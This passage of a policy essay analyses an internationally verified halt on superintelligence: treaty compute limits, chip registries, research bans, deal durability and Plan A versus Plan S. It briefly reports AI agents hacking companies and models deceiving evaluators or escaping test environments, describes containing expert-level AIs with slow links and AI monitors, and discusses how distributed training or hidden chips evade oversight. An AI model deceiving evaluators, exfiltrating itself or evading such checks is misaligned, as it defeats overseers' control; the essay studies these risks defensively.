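How much checking a joint pause needs depends on how likely the governments think a disaster is. Suppose a government thinks a race to superintelligence has probability *p* of ending in a disaster for everyone. It values winning without a disaster at 10, losing without a disaster at −10, a disaster at −90, and nobody building superintelligence at 0. If its rival holds back, building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is less than the 0 it gets by also holding back once *p* exceeds 10%.

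If the rival is secretly building, joining in turns certain defeat into an even chance of winning. That is worth an extra 10(1 − *p*), assuming that a second builder doesn't make disaster more likely. The government should therefore hold back as long as the chance *q* that its rival is cheating is low enough:

*q* < (10*p* − 1) / (9*p*).

| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Highest chance of cheating the government could accept |
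|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 12% | 19% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 74% |

The values are invented, but they show how fear can substitute for verification. A government that is only just worried enough to consider holding back needs to be almost sure that its rival is complying. One that puts the chance of disaster at 30% would hold back even if it thought the rival was probably cheating.

A government that sees the danger would want to know if a rival was cheating, because a disaster in the rival's laboratory would kill its own people too. If the rival doesn't see the danger, the government has good reason to expect it to cheat. Rivals may stop developing dangerous AI without being able to check on each other very well, but they are unlikely to stay safe that way.

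### The draft treaty

The treaty would begin with the US and China and then bring in as many other countries as possible. Its main rules would cover chips, training and research.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
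| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier | Banned or monitored |
| Running existing models | Allowed if inspectors can verify how the chips are used |

These limits are strict. The EU's AI Act adds duties only at ten times the computation that the treaty would ban, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the banned amount. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

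Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections to one another, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic speed, such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the banned amount, 10²⁴. Ten clusters working together could reach it in about ten weeks, so the treaty treats chips connected for a shared job as one cluster. It also restricts research into methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites.

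The limits on research go further than most arms control. They cover research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. Without these limits, a cap on computation would weaken over time, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three a year.

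Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and think perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Officials could track that many people, but inspectors could easily miss a small group working on a different kind of AI that might need only ordinary computers.

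The inspection rules also have a political weakness. A country suspected of cheating must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after every member of the governing council has agreed. The first members are the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty promises asylum.

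Sanctions and other pressure would normally come before force. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, including those in countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues think it is safer to write this option down, with conditions, than to leave it implicit.

They concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the US lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments could use the treaty's monitoring for authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That comparison doesn't apply if alignment fails, because nobody would control the superintelligence. The stronger defence then is that even a serious risk of tyranny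 is better than near-certain extinction.

### How much new technology a halt needs

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it today, even though many verification tools don't work yet. They think so because the owner must turn off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off.

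There are intermediate options. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, at least with 2025 algorithms. Inspectors could therefore have operators fit slow network cables, so that the chips could still run models for customers but would be of little use for training. Inspectors could also work inside the data centre full-time, as they do at American nuclear power plants. Better tools would let owners use more chips for more purposes with fewer inspections.

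So a crude halt, like crude limits on a country's own companies, doesn't depend on new tools. Research would make a halt less burdensome, which may determine whether governments agree to one.

Even if every declared chip is off, undeclared chips could still be running. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If alignment is going to fail, research on finding hidden chips and secret projects may therefore be worth more than research on precise monitoring at known sites, because governments could shut those sites down instead of monitoring them.

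The other problem is existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training, because running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. But a model that can do AI research is also dangerous to run, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" feared that models would soon be able to do it. Inspectors would then have to examine the content of a model's work. Cankaya's exact re-running could help confirm that an operator declared that work honestly, but someone would still have to recognise forbidden research in it.

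### Four possible futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher's research agenda from May 2025, compares a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI and use them when they decide to. In "US National Project", the US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere else. "Light-Touch" leaves private companies largely in charge. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

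Barnett and Scher rated each future for four kinds of catastrophe:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two people who already favoured a halt. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but don't factor it into the ratings, which therefore apply only to a halt that works. A failed halt could be much worse. For example, a country might bomb a data centre it wrongly believed was breaking the rules.

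Threat of Sabotage is the most interesting alternative to a treaty because it needs less cooperation. A country might stop AI development because it expects a rival to wreck its data centres, even without an agreement. But each side would have to see what the other was building and be able to disrupt it in time. Security would also have to prevent terrorists from stealing models without keeping out a rival state. Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would last, and suggest that making it stable might require so much shared monitoring that it would resemble the off switch.

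MIRI judged in April 2026 that the world was closest to Light-Touch. If alignment is going to fail, Light-Touch is one of the two futures in which Barnett and Scher think people are most likely to lose control.

### Alignment research as a warning

Alignment researchers could still be useful if they can't solve alignment, because they may be best able to show that it isn't solved. Anthropic planned to do this in its pessimistic scenario by collecting evidence that safety techniques don't work. Verification tools can't supply that evidence, since a government may be able to detect a secret training run with a power meter but can't use one to learn why the resulting model would be dangerous.

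Evidence of AI misbehaviour seems to influence what governments ask for. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents hacking other companies before the White House published its September accord with AI companies. The accord calls for controls to prevent such hacking. In China, a national standards committee has issued non-binding guidance that lists models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves as risks, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express.

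These examples are only suggestive, because the hacking cases were incidents rather than research findings, and neither government responded by limiting training. Research could make a stronger case by showing whether an incident came from a bug developers can fix or from a fault that recurs in more capable models.

Not all alignment research helps in this way, since training that improves only a model's surface behaviour would delay the warning. In this scenario, the most useful alignment researchers look for failures and publish what they find. Their work would also matter during a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

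### Politics and norms

Political work is another lever, and it needs almost no new technology. MIRI's choices are some evidence that political work is important. It spent most of its history on technical alignment research, then shifted its focus towards policy and communications starting in 2023. It works on verification, but it also puts a lot of effort into persuading people that a halt is necessary.

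Norms among scientists could help too. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Governments could start similarly with AI by restricting publication and funding. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so many would leave a field that became disreputable or illegal. But a norm that 99% of researchers accept may fail if the other 1% can build the system. AI companies also have much stronger commercial reasons to continue than most of those biologists had.

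The claim that enforcement is the only lever is therefore most plausible when "enforcement" includes laws, inspectors, sanctions and turning off the chips. It is much less plausible as a claim about technical research, because political work could make governments willing to use the crude methods they already have, and alignment research could give them a reason to use those methods.

### Can anyone affect the outcome?

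A sceptic might reply that if alignment is going to fail, everyone is probably doomed whatever a funder does. Companies would be close to building superintelligence, governments would be racing one another, and few leaders would believe the warnings until it was too late. On this view, a funder should ignore this scenario and spend money where it could make a difference, such as on alignment research in case the problem turns out to be solvable.

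This reasoning conflates the technical question of whether researchers can align AI with the political question of whether governments can agree to stop. If researchers can't align AI, it doesn't follow that governments can't agree. Repeated failures may even make agreement easier by giving governments more reason to act. They might also support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

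MIRI also says that many policies lack political will, but that this can change suddenly. A near miss or a surge of public concern could, within weeks, change what governments are willing to do. Governments would then have to use whatever plans and tools people had already prepared.

The sceptic has a stronger argument about timing, because the point of no return may pass without a clear sign. Preparing for a halt is a bet that a convincing warning will arrive while governments can still act on it. The stakes could justify some spending even if such a warning is unlikely, but they don't justify treating this scenario as the only one that matters.

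### What governments were willing to do in late 2026

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" shows how little the US government had asked of AI companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. His administration used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title doesn't refer to the kind of system that MIRI wants to ban.

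The one-page accord calls on each company to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Several companies at the meeting, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

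The accord has no legal force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by someone who negotiated with companies at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that they "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could prove a breach. The article finds only one firm promise, to meet regularly about standards. Even if every company kept to the accord, it would not limit the size of a training run or the capability of a model.

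The US and China have made some progress on talking to each other about AI. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

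Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, but China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

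MIRI suggests starting toward its treaty with modest steps like these. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The incident channel fits the early part of this plan, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of information about training runs or any limit on them.

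Their other actions make a limit look less likely. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said the US "must stay ahead", but the treaty would require it to give up its lead. Zhao points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development, he also proposed blocking chip sales to China. China may reasonably wonder whether such a plan is meant to improve safety or to keep it behind.

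Trump's position on regulation is unsettled, but he opposes expensive limits more clearly than he opposes all limits. VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the November summit in Shenzhen. He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations that would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

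### Research or willingness

The chance that an agreement succeeds is *w* × *s*, where *w* is the chance that enough governments become willing to make one in time and *s* is the chance that it works if they do. If *w* is 5% and *s* is 40%, the overall chance is 2%. Research that raised *s* by ten percentage points would increase the overall chance to 2.5%, while political work that raised *w* by ten points would increase it to 6%.

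The figures are invented, but as of late 2026 there is good reason to think that political will is scarcer than workable methods. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty could already work with crude methods, but they say the political will for it doesn't exist. They may be too confident about the methods, but neither the US nor China has proposed a limit that would test them.

That doesn't settle where the next researcher or dollar should go. Raising *w* by ten points means changing the policy of two great powers, which may be far beyond what one more campaigner can do. Raising *s* may be easier, since so few people work on technical verification. The work also takes different skills, and a good hardware engineer may be a poor lobbyist.

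Research can also make leaders somewhat more willing to halt dangerous training. If inspectors could confirm that chips were only running permitted models, a halt would leave much of the AI industry's business intact. That would partly answer Trump's worry about the trillions of dollars, but it would not change his view that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". A leader who believes that has little reason to want a halt, however well inspectors could verify it. To change his mind, someone would have to convince him that nobody can win. Alignment researchers are better placed to produce evidence for that than people who build verification tools.

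## How long enforced limits can last

If governments agree to limit AI development, the limits help only for as long as they hold. How long they need to hold depends on why alignment is failing. They have to last indefinitely if alignment is impossible in principle, but only until the research is done if it is just slow. Limits that end too soon still give everyone alive some extra years, but they only delay the disaster.

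### The chance that a deal survives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a joint slowdown by the US and China. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that such a deal would dissolve or become much less effective within five years, with a wide margin of error. He thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally to the risk.

If the chance of failure each year is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. A 35% chance of failing within five years makes *h* about 8.3%, and a 40% chance makes it about 9.7%.

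| Years | Chance that the deal is still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% |
| 20 | 13–18% |
| 30 | 5–8% |
| 100 | Less than 1 in 5,000 |

A deal that had to hold for a century would almost certainly fail. The deal would have at least a 50% chance of lasting that long only if its yearly risk of failure were below 0.7%, less than a tenth of Lifland's estimate.

If alignment is solvable but slow, the deal has to last until researchers solve it. Let *r* be the yearly chance that they succeed and *h* the yearly chance that the deal fails. The chance that they succeed before the deal fails is then about *r*/(*r* + *h*). With *h* at 9%, this is 53% if the research takes ten years on average and 18% if it takes fifty. Halving *h* would raise these figures to 69% and 31%. If alignment is impossible, the chance of success is zero whatever *h* is, and halving *h* only increases the average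 delay from 11 years to 22.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, but the constant rate gives 58–64%. The constant rate could still be right for the first five years, and the 48% estimate right for all ten, if a deal that survives the first five has only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five. If that lower rate continued, the chance of lasting twenty years would be 33–39%.

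Nuclear arms control gives some idea of how long enforced limits on AI might last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, notes that the START and New START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, blames growing global tensions for the loss of such agreements. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* dates the decline to 2002, when President George W. Bush decided to leave a treaty limiting missile defences.

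On the other hand, Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, count more than five decades of largely successful cooperation between the US and Russia. A single deal with a 9% yearly risk of collapse would have less than a 1% chance of lasting fifty years. The two countries instead relied on a series of agreements, and they could survive a gap between two of them because each side already had enough weapons to deter the other. But a gap of a year or two in AI limits could be long enough for someone to build superintelligence.

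Political decisions ended most of these agreements, and better inspections would probably not have saved them. Verification research can therefore reduce only part of the risk. Suppose an agreement has a 9% risk of ending each year, half from cheating and lost confidence and half from governments deciding to leave. Tools that halved the risk from cheating and lost confidence would raise its chance of lasting twenty years from 15% to 25%. That would be a large gain, though better inspections could also end a deal by exposing a minor breach that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

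### Better algorithms

A limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, limits on compute would be useless.

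Nobody knows how fast this would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's estimate covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

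The highest of these estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, implies that the compute needed halves every two months. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a figure similar to earlier ones.

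A treaty that restricted research would slow this progress. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that the factor would fall to about 1.5 a year. He chose this figure after corresponding with the people who drafted MIRI's treaty.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, and a treaty bans training above 10²⁴, as MIRI's draft does. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, developers could train the model within the limit after ln(1,000)/ln *g* years.

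| Yearly factor | Where the figure comes from | Years until the model fits under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a world with research restrictions | 17 |
| 3 | The figure Rahman uses for a world without restrictions | 6.3 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 |
| 60 | MIRI's high estimate | 1.7 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold would make the ban last only about two years longer if the yearly factor is three, and one year longer if it is ten. Slowing research therefore does much more to prolong the ban.

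A limit on compute might itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as developers use more compute. Epoch AI reports that in small runs of 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, but in runs thirty times as large it was 26 times as efficient. If future improvements follow this pattern, they will help people with small clusters much less than the usual estimates suggest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test the largest past advances.

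But the experiments behind the transformer result used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. There is also evidence that researchers can do useful work with very little compute. Aaron Scher of MIRI cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide.

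Better data could also get around the limit. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute to train. A treaty that lets people keep using today's best models also lets them use those models to produce training data, unless inspectors check for it.

### More chips in more places

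Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing through ordinary sales and smuggling, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. If governments start tracking new chips sooner, they will have fewer untracked chips to find later.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% could still provide a lot of computing power. Of the data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone, 1.5% would be about 60,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks if they were all H100s. Many were slower, but companies have bought many more chips since. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips, which is some reassurance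 about a ten-year deal but not about a permanent one.

Rahman found that developers could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware spread across sites too small for regulators to monitor. He recommends several countermeasures that work best together:

- **A chip registry with location checks.** Training across many sites is less efficient, so it takes more chips in total, and a registry that covers most chips makes them hard to obtain. Rahman rates this as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. Chips already in use mostly lack the necessary features.
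- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Running hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom might report the project. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. This would help much less against a foreign government's project.
- **A limit on memory as well as computing power.** Rahman would require owners to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s have. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.
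- **Inspections at short notice.** Finding one site could lead inspectors to the rest. The US and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year.

Financial investigators could also look for suspicious purchases, since large projects would need hardware worth millions or billions of dollars. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to reveal very little.

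These measures would make violations more expensive and easier to discover, but Rahman doesn't think any one of them would stop a determined state. Ansari says that if training across many sites keeps improving, the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade. He considers Mueller's sceptical argument the strongest, which is that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That goes too far while frontier training still needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few factories, but it becomes more plausible as the amount of compute needed falls.

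### Restricting research

If compute limits alone can't last, governments have to slow the research that erodes them. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check that a country is complying with a ban on such research or to make violations less likely.

Limits are easier to enforce on known AI organisations. Their researchers could register plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. An AI system could check their code and show inspectors only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. More intrusive options include monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure offices that ban personal devices.

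Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective sources of evidence about secret projects. He also discusses international search warrants and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so, so governments may not use such a power even when a treaty gives it to them.

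Inspectors could also make secret research less useful without finding it. Scher suggests they review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for relevant methods that weren't known before the ban. A secret group with a small cluster might still invent a better algorithm, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use the algorithm in a large data centre.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold cut in effort would mean that a fall in compute requirements that would otherwise take three years would take thirty. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the easiest discoveries might continue and the people still working would be unusually determined.

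The calculation also assumes that people do the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs only the systems and enough chips to run them. Watching AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than watching people, but the systems are easy to copy and hard to find. A ban would therefore work best if it began before AI could do most AI research.

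Restricting research also restricts what people may investigate and tell one another. Scher warns that governments could use some of his measures for political repression and surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could block harmless work, because it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead.

US law would be a serious obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would struggle to show that one small improvement in training efficiency poses such a threat, because it may become dangerous only when someone combines it with many others. Mark and Scher think a law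 requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would have a better chance in court.

A more encouraging example comes from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and chose heavy water, which they could never get enough of. So keeping even one result secret can matter a great deal. But these physicists did so voluntarily, during a war, and did not have to keep the secret indefinitely.

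Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2040*, wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look*. Publishing that much would help alignment researchers, but it would also give better algorithms to anyone running a secret project. Governments could let only approved researchers see sensitive results, but the public would then have to trust those researchers.

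People might accept the drawbacks of enforced limits for a few years while researchers work on alignment. If alignment is impossible in principle, they would have to accept them permanently.

### Scaling slowly or stopping first

*AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the US and China move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. About five years into the deal, they reach AI as capable as top human experts and pause there to work on alignment. They go on to superintelligence only when they are very confident they can align it, which in the scenario takes another five years.

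The plan doesn't assume that the expert-level AIs are fully aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would work in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and alert people to anything suspicious. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan includes a pause before building one.

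The alternative, "Plan S", begins with a halt of at least three to five years, after which countries would develop AI much more slowly than under Plan A. Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on the current course, but he prefers Plan A, mainly because the deal might not last. If it collapsed after three years of Plan A, people would already have used better AI to do alignment research and improve their decisions. After three years of Plan S, they would have gained time but much less useful work from AI.

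He also guesses that a deal is more likely to decline under Plan S than under Plan A, where more capable AI could help people invent ways to keep it stable. He isn't confident about this, since more capable AI could also destabilise a deal. Hidden chips are another argument for Plan A, because a secret project is less of a threat if everyone else already has better AI. During a long halt, such a project might overtake them.

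Lifland concedes that a halt is simpler and carries less risk of someone misjudging the danger and scaling too fast. He thinks Plan S might be better if the risk of decline were very low. Even then, he would want people to build superintelligence, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

In a rough comparison, which plan has the better odds depends heavily on how durable the deal is. Suppose that Plan A takes ten years and Plan S takes twenty, that either succeeds if the deal lasts, and that Plan A carries an extra chance *c* of a disastrous misjudgment. If *h* is the yearly risk that the deal fails, Plan S has the better odds only when *c* is greater than 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰. That threshold is 58–64% at Lifland's rates, but it would be 18% if the yearly risk were only 2%. The comparison ignores what each plan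 would leave behind if the deal collapsed partway, which could be useful alignment research or AI that is closer to being dangerous.

Critics who prefer a halt think a misjudgment is quite likely. Plan S has a simple rule that nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep judging, year after year, how much capability is safe, without yielding to companies that want to move faster. Nobody has worked out how to write regulations that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones. The critics point to human cloning as a technology that people have largely managed not to develop.

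Some critics also doubt that expert-level AI would help much with alignment. They think the work that AI does well, or soon will, isn't what holds alignment research back. If they're right, Plan A would bring the world closer to dangerous AI without bringing it much closer to a solution. A collapse would then be worse, because companies would have less left to do before they could build superintelligence.

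Friedman's objection is political. He argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy depends on, and he notes that Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening. A halt of several years would also require a large political change. It would be easier to explain and check than Plan A, but AI companies would have to give up more.

Some people who want a long halt would use it to make humans more intelligent. They argue that people should not make an irreversible decision about superintelligence with their present abilities. More intelligent people might solve alignment, or find better ways to do without superintelligence. Defenders of Plan A reply that enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster, and that raising the intelligence of most of the population would take well over thirty years, even if the public accepted it. At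 Lifland's rates, a deal has a 5–8% chance of lasting thirty years. A small group of enhanced researchers could be ready sooner, but they would still need about twenty years to grow up if enhancement began with embryos.

If alignment is impossible in principle, Plan A's condition for moving on to superintelligence would never be honestly met. The plan would become a permanent halt at the level of top human experts, with millions of capable AI systems in use and strong commercial pressure to continue. Plan S would stop further from dangerous capabilities, so a breach would take longer to become catastrophic and inspectors would have more time to find it.

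## If alignment takes great effort: what one more researcher buys

If alignment is hard but solvable, researchers must do a great deal of work to get it right before anyone builds dangerous systems. More researchers would help, and so would more time for those already working on it. Someone who could do either alignment or verification research therefore has to compare how much they could contribute to alignment directly with how much time their verification work could gain for other alignment researchers.

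### A model of the choice

Suppose the chance of solving alignment rises with total progress,

*P* = *N*ᵃ × *T*,

where *N* is the number of alignment researchers and *T* is the number of years they have. The exponent *a*, which is at most 1, measures how well people work in parallel. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If *a* is 0.5, doubling it raises progress by only 41%, because people repeat one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

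One more alignment researcher raises progress by a fraction *a*/*N*. A governance researcher who delays dangerous AI by an average of *D* years raises it by *D*/*T*. The two do equal good when

*D* = *aT*/*N*.

With invented values of 1,000 alignment researchers, three years and *a* = 1, *D* is 0.003 years, so one alignment researcher is worth 1.1 days of delay.

Governance researchers are unlikely to add a day of delay each. They are more likely to achieve nothing or to help bring about a long delay together. To match alignment researchers per head, two hundred of them would need to produce an expected delay of 0.6 years. That means raising the chance of a one-year delay by 60 percentage points, or the chance of a ten-year delay by 6 points. With *a* = 0.5 the figures are 30 and 3 points, because extra alignment researchers then help less while extra years help as much as before.

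Any group of 200 people would be very unlikely to raise the chance of a one-year delay by 60 percentage points. Raising the chance of a ten-year delay by six points is more plausible, so the case for governance research in this scenario depends mostly on long delays.

### How many people work on each

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed recent headcount, estimates the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year. The figures come from team web pages, LinkedIn and published research, and a commenter inferred from past upward revisions that the count might be too low by 50–100%.

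The estimate looks low for the companies. It gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated that those three companies and xAI had roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 staff, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Using her figure for the companies would raise the technical total to about 890, and a year's growth would take it to nearly 1,100.

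So 1,000 is a reasonable guess for *N* in late 2026, though "technical safety" is broader than alignment. The 2025 count includes about 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mainly evaluate models. Mentat also points out that Olson's column doesn't define safety work.

Nobody seems to have counted technical governance researchers separately. The 500 non-technical staff include 50 at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, and few of them build verification tools. The Institute for Progress's figure of barely 50 people worldwide is consistent with the turnout at a Berkeley workshop on AI verification, where about 40 people met to plan the field's next steps. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes that field as still tiny and short of talent and money.

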